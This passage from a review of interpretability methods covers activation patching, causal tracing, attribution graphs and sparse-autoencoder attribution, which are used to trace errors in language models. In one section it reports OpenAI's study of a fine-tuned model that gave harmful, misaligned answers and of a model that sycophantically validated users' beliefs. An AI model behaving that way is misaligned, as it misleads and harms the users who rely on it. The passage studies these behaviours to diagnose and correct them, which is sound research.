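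Backup components are a harder problem because they change their behavior when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. They think the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice.

A successful patch can also point to the wrong place. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head alone does not. The neuron's saved value already reflects the correct results of earlier steps. Similarly, a patch at a late layer might repair an error that arose much earlier. Path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component, helps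 to distinguish late errors from earlier ones by showing which components pass the change on.

### Causal tracing

The best-known early use of patching in language models is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They compared three runs on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle":

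- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that encode the words "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset the activation at one layer and one token to its clean value. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

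Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ be the probabilities of the right answer in the clean run, the corrupted run and the run that restores activation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the activation are

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the answer has to be there just before the output.

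Meng and colleagues then restored different kinds of components at the last token of the name. Restoring multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. The effects of restoring single activations do not add up to the total effect, because successive layers at the same token carry much of the same information.

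Causal tracing has a basic limitation as a way to locate errors, because it needs a clean run in which the model gives the right answer. If a model wrongly places the Space Needle in Portland, its activations may contain no association with Seattle to restore. A researcher could still trace "Portland" to find where the model retrieves the wrong city.

The result also depends on the kind and amount of corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used can let the model recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models with up to 6 billion weights, found that using a different corruption method or output measure can change the conclusions. It recommends replacing words with other words instead of adding noise. Even a reliable trace doesn't by itself show which layer to edit to correct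 a fact.

### Estimating many ablations at once

Patching requires a separate run for every component. This is practical for a few hundred combinations of layers and tokens, but researchers at OpenAI wanted to test about 2 million directions in activation space. Component attribution estimates the effect of every direction from a single run and its gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly.

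*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the version of attribution used at OpenAI. Let $a$ be the model's activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $d$ a direction that may have contributed to an answer. The direct test is ablation, which here means replacing the activation along that direction, $a \cdot d$, with its average, $\bar a \cdot d$. Let $L$ be the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. If ablation raises $L$, the direction had made the answer more likely.

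Let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. Along $d$, the loss changes by about $g \cdot d$ for each unit of activation, and ablation changes the activation by $(\bar a - a) \cdot d$. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big).$$

For example, suppose that $g \cdot d = -0.4$ and that the activation along $d$ is 3 above average. The attribution score is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, so ablation should raise the loss by 1.2. That would make the answer about 3.3 times less likely, since $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$.

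The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same between the actual activation and the average. Suppose later layers respond to the activation along this direction only up to 1 above average. At 3 above average, a slight change has no effect, so $g \cdot d = 0$ and the score is 0. But full ablation takes the activation down to the average, and the loss might still rise by 1.2. The score would then miss a direction that is a real cause of the answer.

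Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as one remedy, which averages the gradient over several points between the average activation and the actual one. In the example, the gradient is −1.2 over the first third of the range and 0 over the rest, so its mean is −0.4 and the estimate is 1.2 again. This method requires extra computation, and they used the simple score.

### Sparse autoencoders

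Attribution can score any direction, but someone has to supply the directions. Superposition makes single neurons a poor choice, so researchers often use the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates each activation as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and each unit $i$ of the dictionary, called a latent, has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$. Most of the strengths are zero.

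Researchers label a latent afterward by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens that its direction makes more likely. Unlike a probe, the dictionary can reveal a variable that nobody thought to look for.

The dictionary can also divide the model's concepts badly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe two common faults, feature splitting and feature absorption. In splitting, a single concept becomes many narrow latents. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes with "during", and found no latent in their dictionary that was active on all twelve. Their dictionary came from a relative of the SAE that has the same problem. In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one, so the general latent might represent U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

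Both faults can mislead someone looking for the source of an error. If an SAE splits the kitchen feature into ten latents, each may receive a small attribution score even though the feature as a whole caused the error. If a latent for "kitchen after starting in the bedroom" has absorbed part of the general kitchen latent, the general latent will not activate on those walks, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the room.

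### OpenAI's study of misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing combined attribution with an SAE to explain why a model sometimes behaves in unintended ways. OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). It selected the latents whose activity had changed most, then steered the model with each one by adding or subtracting its direction during a run. That method can miss important causes because the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behavior. It also requires two closely related models.

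The new method needs only one model. The researchers have it answer the same prompt several times, and because the output involves random draws, some answers show the bad behavior and others do not. They pair a bad answer $C$ with a good answer $C'$, calculate the attribution scores for both over the tokens of the prompt, and subtract. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ:

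$$\delta_C - \delta_{C'} = -\big((g_C - g_{C'}) \cdot d\big)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big).$$

A latent ranks high if it was already active on the prompt and favored the bad answer over the good one. The method misses latents that first become active partway through the answer. Averaging the differences over tokens and pairs reduces the influence of any particular wording.

In the first case, OpenAI had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and the model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of answers. Several of the highest-ranking latents favored words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". In the second case, a model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have, and they used 148 pairs.

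In both cases, they compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. They used these latents to try to steer the misaligned model away from the behavior and the well-behaved model toward it. GPT-5 graded the results for the misalignment case. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models, and their average effect was larger than that of the latents chosen by activation difference.

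This is good evidence that attribution is a better way to select candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not find this result surprising, since the activation difference does not measure causation. But steering checks the scores only indirectly, because it shows the effect of forcing a latent up or down, while the score estimates how much the latent contributed at its actual strength. A more direct check would be to ablate the high-ranking latents on the original prompts and compare the change in loss with the predicted change.

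#### The same latent in both cases

One latent ranked first by attribution in both cases and produced each behavior more strongly than any other latent tested. Steering toward it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The latent responds most to heated political writing and makes words such as "screaming" and "unacceptable" more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering toward it made the model's answers aggressive and incendiary.

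A latent can cause a behavior without explaining why the model shows that behavior rather than another. If the provocative latent is active on a prompt, a researcher can't tell from this alone whether the model will give harmful advice or agree with something it should dispute. Something else must determine which it does, perhaps other latents or the content of the prompt. The latent may also increase other kinds of bad behavior that nobody tested for.

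The steering results are particularly easy to overinterpret. An evaluator is likely to mark an incendiary answer as misaligned whatever caused the original misalignment, so a latent for an extreme tone could steer strongly without being the source of the errors. Attribution is somewhat better evidence because it requires the latent to be active on the prompt. A latent with a steep gradient but only average activity could steer very well, yet its attribution score would be 0. The provocative latent passed this test in both cases, so it probably contributed to the original answers. The two behaviors might also share a real cause, such as a general tendency toward over-the-top responses. To test this, researchers could ablate the latent and check whether both behaviors become rarer while other answers stay the same.

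#### From conduct to facts

Both cases concern a model's conduct, for which there is no true state of the world to compare with the activations. The method also applies where there is one, because it needs only pairs of good and bad answers. Suppose the house network sometimes continues "hall, east" correctly with "west" and sometimes wrongly with "north". If the hall latent most favors "north" over "west", the network has probably activated the wrong room. If the kitchen latent favors "north", the fault is more likely to be in the transition rule or the output step. Like the provocative latent, a latent that favors "north" after every walk could cause the error without explaining what went wrong on this walk.

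The method is less useful for a fact that the model always gets wrong, because the model never produces a right answer to use in the pairs. A researcher could write one, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers the model itself produced.

### Attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are active at a layer, but not how one feature produces another. To trace those connections, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the outputs of a language model's MLPs using sparsely active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Researchers can replace the MLPs with the transcoder and study the resulting "replacement model" in place of the original.

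For a particular prompt, they fix each attention head's pattern (how strongly it draws on each earlier token) to the original model's values. They also add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The input to each feature $t$ is then a simple sum over earlier features, tokens and error terms $s$:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. An attribution graph draws these sources and features as nodes and each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ as an arrow, all the way to the output. Because the graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, an algorithm removes the least important parts. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while reducing the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20%.

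*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". If a model gave the wrong capital, a graph like this might show whether it had identified the wrong state or retrieved the wrong capital for the right one.

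#### Why the model answers when it should refuse

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an actual error. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. They wanted to know why the model answered this question but declined to answer when they asked about a less well-known researcher.

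They first compared questions about two other people. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. Features that respond to any conversation with an assistant helped activate a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the "can't answer" features. When they asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

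To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature always receives 4 from the features for an assistant conversation and activates only if its total input is positive. With Batkin, the unfamiliar name adds 2, so the total is 6 and the model refuses. With Jordan, the "known answer" features subtract 7, so the total is −3 and the model answers. If they subtracted only 5, the total would be −1 and the model would still answer.

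The Karpathy prompt resembles the last case. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. They suppressed the "can't answer" features, apparently because the model recognized Karpathy's name but couldn't reliably recall any of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. Conversely, activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport.

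This error is like a wrong room in the house network, because the feature for "I know this" is active when it shouldn't be. The intervention supports this diagnosis, but it makes the model refuse to answer rather than name a paper that Karpathy wrote. The trace explains why the model answered at all, though it doesn't show whether the model lacks the correct fact or failed to retrieve it.

The evidence also has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far more than they normally vary to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, as it should have been if the account were complete. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

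#### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. They warn of a very significant likelihood that the method would miss the important computation in a safety audit. A graph that shows no fault is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

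By default, a graph shows only active features, but the model erred in the Karpathy case because its "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues knew to look for these features because they had compared prompts about known and unknown people. Someone who examined only the graph for the Karpathy prompt could easily have missed the suppressed refusal.

The graphs also show which information attention moves between tokens, but not why it moves. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the option for 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the question but doesn't explain how the model selected that option. A graph of a wrong answer would also fail to explain how the model selected it.

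The error terms can also hide the mechanism, because nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. Ameisen and colleagues found that error terms made up almost all the nodes on the words of a deliberately garbled request for malware, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the model's refusal. Models are likely to make mistakes on unusual inputs, so this weakness may often affect debugging.

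The replacement model may also compute the right answer in a different way from the original. Without error terms, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. With error terms, the outputs always match, but the mechanisms may still differ. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. This correlation makes the graph useful for choosing experiments, but when the researchers perturbed both models in the same way, the differences between them grew over successive layers.

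Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, reproduced many of the findings on smaller models with publicly available weights. They also found that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. Earlier work suggests that some models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show a lookup table with separate features for combinations of inputs. Someone investigating an arithmetic error could therefore search for a faulty entry in a table that exists only in the replacement model. The group also compares each graph to a record of one run of a program, because the graph describes a single prompt rather than the model's general method.

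### Attention and downstream connections

Later work has begun to fill the attention gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly an attention head at one token draws on another. Before the head compares the scores for different tokens, each score is a product of the activations at the two positions. If SAEs describe those activations with strengths $f_i$ and $f'_j$, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features,

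$$\sum_{i,j} f_i f'_j \; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d'_j,$$

plus constants and reconstruction errors, where the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head.

In the World War II question, certain heads attended to the option on which "correct answer" features were active. Suppressing those features on option B and injecting them into another option changed the model's answer. When a model answers a multiple-choice question wrongly, the same analysis could show whether it marked the wrong option as correct or marked the right one but failed to attend to it.

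This version has its own drawbacks. It uses SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so features' influence through the MLPs is no longer a simple sum. It also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other tokens, which matters when the error is a failure to attend to the right one.

More of these tools are now public. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, has released circuit tracing with attention, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies attribution graphs to the information that linear probes detect. This could be useful for world models, because a researcher whose probe detected the wrong room could try to trace that reading backward instead of starting from the output.

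Tracing errors is also difficult because two features can look the same to a researcher but have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from May, describes two features that respond to the word "green" and favor green-related output. When the researchers asked the model "What is the color of grass?", inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature connects to later features for the numerical color codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

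They then tested whether such downstream connections help identify which feature affects an answer. They made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could change the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank them. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing would average 0.5, the correct feature's average rank was 0.446 when Opus received the usual descriptions. Adding the downstream connections improved it to 0.355. The test was small, but it suggests that the usual descriptions give little information about which feature caused an answer. Even with the connections, a researcher with several plausible candidates would still have to intervene on each one.

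## Component tracing applied to failures on realistic tasks

Lindsey and colleagues published traces of prompts on which their method worked. On a benchmark or a live website, researchers can't choose which errors the model makes. These errors often occur after thousands of tokens of input, and nobody knows their cause in advance. Three studies from 2026 applied tracing to such errors, all in models that are small by current standards.

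### Which failures enter the sample

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. For each failure, they wanted to explain why the model preferred one particular wrong token to one particular right token. They chose the pair in three steps:

1. They found the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four other language models proposed it, and people checked the proposals.
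2. They searched the model's ten most likely tokens at that point for one that would have put the answer back on course. If they found none, they consulted a larger model's list.
3. They kept the pair only if the replacement really led to a correct answer and the model had clearly preferred the wrong token, making it at least 2.7 times as likely.

About a fifth of the failures survived:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input (tokens) | Usable pairs | Lost for lack of a right token |
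|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Operating apps for a user | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 116 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

This filter probably underrepresents errors caused by a wrong internal state. Suppose the walker in the four-room house is in the kitchen, but the network's hall feature is active and the network outputs "north". Replacing "north" with "west" corrects that move, but the network may go wrong again on the next one because its internal state still represents the wrong room. The pair would then fail step 3, whereas a pair with an error made only in the output step would pass.

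Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out 300 tasks on live websites and did not filter its failures in this way. At each step, they gave the model a list of available actions and instructed it to choose only from that list. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax site, it tried to type into a search field that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked "Shop". The paper's definition of a hallucinated action also covers miscopying the code that identifies a page element, but the most common pattern was inventing elements such as search fields.

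*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared correct answers with complete hallucinations on nine datasets, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The differences between correct and partly wrong answers would probably be smaller.

### The choice of the contrasting answer

Many questions have more than one right answer, and the choice of right answer can change which component gets the blame. After "bedroom, south", the walker in the house is in the hall and can go north or east. Suppose the network outputs "west", and only two attention heads contribute to the scores:

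| | "west" | "east" | "north" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 |

If the researcher contrasts "west" with "east", the difference is 3, and head B accounts for all of it because head A favors both moves equally. If the researcher contrasts "west" with "north", the difference is again 3, but head A accounts for all of it. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the network didn't choose east and the second why it didn't choose north, but neither fully explains why it chose an impossible move.

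Averaging the two contrasts would give each head a score of 1.5. But this requires a list of all the right answers, which is easy to write for a room with two doors but impossible for most text. In one IFEval task, the model must write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest Qwen3 model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. Tan and colleagues contrasted the comma with "and", but a full stop or "where" would also have followed the instruction.

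To test how much the choice of contrast matters, they tried three other contrasts on each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the 10 input tokens that most favored the error stayed the same, far more than chance would produce, so the problem may usually be milder than in the example with two heads. However, the test covers few cases and compares only input tokens, so the blame could still move between internal components that read the same tokens.

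### Tracing errors to words in the prompt

Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of the gradient-based attribution scores. It passes the difference between the two tokens' scores backward through the network and divides it among earlier activations. Each input token gets a positive score if it favored the error and a negative score if it favored the right answer. In the itinerary example, "commas" in the instruction got no negative score in the smallest model but a clearly negative one in the 4-billion-weight model.

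Two people examined each trace and judged whether it explained the failure. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input scores alone were enough to explain the failure in most cases. The most common explanation was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token, as with "commas". In other cases it gave too much weight to an irrelevant one. For example, one function had to return the even digits between two numbers given in either order, so it needed to start counting from the smaller one. The model's code started from `a`, and the error was traced to the "(a" in the function's first line.

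The tables on annotator agreement suggest that 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 24 of 34 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases had explanations. The explained cases are about 13% to 18% of each benchmark's original failures, which include those the filter removed. These figures are rough because some of the paper's counts disagree with each other.

The judgments were also unreliable at first. Before the annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed in only 39% to 58% of cases on which of three types of explanation applied. After the discussion, they agreed in 83% of a further set of EvalPlus cases.

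"Too little weight on a relevant token" can also come close to restating the error, because whenever a model chooses the wrong token, the evidence for the right one was by definition too weak. The diagnosis is more informative when a larger model succeeds on the same prompt and gives the relevant token more weight. Even then, part of the result is built into the method. As the larger models came to prefer the right tokens, the scores for the instructions, the task and the earlier answer all became more negative, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence of genuine improvement. But the scores are shares of the difference between the right and wrong tokens, so their total has to move roughly with that difference.

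#### The masking test

To check the scores, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This worked in all 60 cases and took an average of 1.7 tokens. With ordinary gradients, a simpler method, it worked in 96.7% of cases and took 3.7 tokens. The scores therefore identify tokens that influence the error, and do so better than gradients.

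But the test requires only that the model stop choosing the wrong token, so it could have chosen another wrong one instead. Masking also didn't test the most common diagnosis. To test whether the model gave "commas" too little weight, a researcher would have to strengthen that word's influence and see whether the comma disappears. If the 60 cases included MATH failures that the annotators couldn't explain, as seems likely for a random sample from all four benchmarks, masking "fixed" those too.

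For short inputs, a researcher could do a similar test without access to the model's internals by deleting one token at a time and rerunning the model. This would take 54 runs for the average IFEval prompt but more than 12,000 for the average GAIA2 input, so attribution saves far more work on GAIA2.

### From words to components

Knowing which words influenced an output doesn't locate the fault inside the network. For failures that the input scores didn't explain, Tan and colleagues drew attribution graphs in which each node is the whole activation at one layer and one token. These coarse nodes keep the graphs manageable. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so an input of 54 tokens has about 1,500 possible connections between two adjacent layers, and one of 12,374 tokens has about 77 million.

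In one graph, the model had to repeat a request and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets. The brackets' influence grew sharply at layer 16 and exceeded that of "First", but contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 reversed this. A researcher could investigate those layers, but the prompt suggests a simpler explanation. The word after the request there is "First", so the model probably just kept copying. The graph doesn't show which attention heads did the copying or why it didn't stop.

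The graphs were least useful for mathematics. When approximating $(1.0175)^{20}$, the model wrote 1.4 and then the digit 0 instead of 1. The error presumably arose while it was calculating the power, but a graph that treats each activation as a single node can't follow that calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons, which they haven't yet done systematically.

In the graphs they analyzed, the largest changes in influence usually came between layers 20 and 26 of the model's 28. They recommend intervening in the last six to eight layers but didn't test this. The changes may be largest there only because these layers are closest to the output.

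#### Breaking a model in a different way

Aghzal and colleagues tested components directly by starting from valid web actions and changing one component at a time. They amplified the output of each MLP tenfold and added noise to each attention head. Changing most components had little effect. Some changes made the model produce invalid actions, but these didn't resemble its natural errors. For example, amplifying the MLP at layer 15 turned a valid code for a page element into "VA R-" followed by a long string of digits. The natural errors were well-formed references to plausible elements, such as a field for searching by make, model or keyword.

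A test like this can find components the model needs to copy an action correctly, but those components don't necessarily cause it to invent search fields.

They then changed several components at once in the failed cases. The best of dozens of combinations strengthened all the attention heads at layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs at layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. This result probably looks a little better than it is because it was the best of so many attempts. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is distributed over many components. That is plausible, but scaling whole heads and MLPs could also be too crude. In the taxi model, overlapping features within the same activations caused the errors, and scaling entire components would have been a poor way to separate them.

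### Why a matching successful run is hard to find

A web agent's failures rarely have a suitable clean run for activation patching, because its successful and failed actions usually come from different websites, tasks and histories.

Aghzal and colleagues therefore corrupted parts of the prompt with noise instead, in cases where the model had wrongly started to write "Search". Corrupting the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while corrupting the task description left it near 0.68. Restoring the clean activation at the last layer raised the probability by 0.36, but a patch so close to the output gives little information about the source of the error. Restoring a single attention or MLP output never recovered more than 0.075.

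The experiment shows that the list contributes to the error, but not which of its properties is responsible. The list also isn't always necessary for a correct action. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element, so it could copy the element from its own history when the list was corrupted.

They also tried to construct matching pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list and running the model again. The model then hallucinated in only 38% of cases, and the two runs soon diverged. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time.

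Aghzal and colleagues treat this as evidence that patching between paired runs won't work for agents, but the divergence matters only for steps after the first. In the 38% of cases where the model did hallucinate, the two prompts differed by a single entry at the first step, which makes them good pairs for patching within that step. However, researchers would be studying errors they had induced by removing an option, and these may not have the same cause as natural ones.

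### Errors that begin before the wrong token

Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe ranked an upcoming hallucinated action above a valid one 80% of the time. The fault may therefore begin before the first wrong token, and in a long task it may begin at an earlier step.

Ding and colleagues tried to follow this development through whole answers. They trained seven probes for activities such as recalling knowledge, applying rules, committing to an answer and checking it. For example, to answer whether someone born in 2000 could vote in the United States in 2017, the model should recall the voting age, work out that the person was at most 17, commit to "no" and perhaps check the result.

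The ratio of checking to commitment averaged about 4.2 in correct answers and 1.1 in hallucinations. It was lower for hallucinations in all four Qwen2.5 models, three LLaMA models and an older Qwen model. A second measure, the agreement between attention and MLPs about the activities that support an answer, was lower for hallucinations in three of the Qwen2.5 models but higher in the smallest.

This is fairly good evidence that failed answers contain less of whatever the checking probe detects, but much weaker evidence that too little checking causes the failures. A model that lacks the relevant facts has less to check, so missing knowledge could cause both the missing check and the wrong answer. The probe may also respond to phrases that typically accompany checking. Comparing group averages can't show which of these happened in a particular failure.

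They also sorted the hallucinations into five types, such as committing too early or checking without correcting the answer. They built an automatic classifier from the definitions of these types, and it identified 99% of the early commitments but only 9% of the answers with "fragmented support", so at least some of the types are too vague to serve as a diagnosis. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, identify layers where hallucinations appear to begin, but they alter only words in the prompt, not the layers themselves.

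### A wrong picture of the page, or an ignored one?

The web agent's error looks like a fault in a world model, since the agent acts as if the page had a search field. Aghzal and colleagues decoded the model's intermediate activations with the logit lens and found that words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" dominated the later layers before a hallucinated action. At layer 24, the top word was often the Chinese word for "search". The model therefore seems to represent a general action before the specific words for it, and that action suits websites in general better than this page.

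That observation fits two faults. The model may wrongly represent the page as having a search field, or it may represent the page correctly while its later layers follow the usual strategy anyway. Aghzal and colleagues couldn't tell which. Their probes predict whether the next action will be valid, which doesn't show how the model represents the page. Adding the probe's direction during a run prevented many hallucinations, but the effect weakened when they changed the format of the action list, so the direction is partly tied to formatting. A ready-made sparse autoencoder didn't help, because the latents that best separated valid from hallucinated actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

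Researchers could test this more directly by training a probe to detect whether the page has a search field. The action lists would supply the labels, so this is one of the few realistic tasks where researchers know the relevant part of the true state. If the probe detected no search field just before the model tried to use one, and editing the representation the probe reads did not change the action, the fault would probably lie in how the model uses its representation of the page.

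## Does finding the component make the error correctable?

Repair is an imperfect test of whether researchers have found the source of an error. Changing the component that causes an error should correct it, and in the taxi model, supplying the true position did prevent many of the failures. But researchers have also corrected outputs by editing components that had no special connection to them, and they have failed to correct errors whose location they knew fairly well.

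### Editing where causal tracing points

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit facts. Causal tracing restores activations one place at a time to find where a model recalls a fact. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. They chose which layer to edit using tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits to individual facts should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

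Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly and used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, for example by moving the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. This inserts errors instead of removing them, but the operation is the same. Their measure of success was the rewrite score,

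$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the model certain of it. They compared this score with the tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighboring MLPs.

At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing effects alone explained 1.6% of the variance in the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

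These figures should be interpreted with care because ROME nearly always works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But ROME's high scores can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added most when the model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, which is the task closest to causal tracing.

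Hase and colleagues prefer the reading that causal tracing and editing find different things, rather than that tracing is wrong about where facts are. Tracing finds the activations that carry a fact during a normal run, while editing finds places where a change can override it. All layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer may outweigh what five or ten others contribute. If an early attention head in the house network wrongly writes "hall", a researcher could correct the output without changing the head, by making a later MLP write "kitchen" strongly enough.

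The second reading is more plausible, partly because other ways of locating facts lead to the same mismatch. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked words. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. Three different methods agreed on the location in both models, so a defect in causal tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. (The 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, since it compares averages for whole layers, while they compared individual facts.)

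### Whether a successful edit is evidence for a location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question of whether an edit that changes the model's behavior as intended shows that the researcher found the right location.

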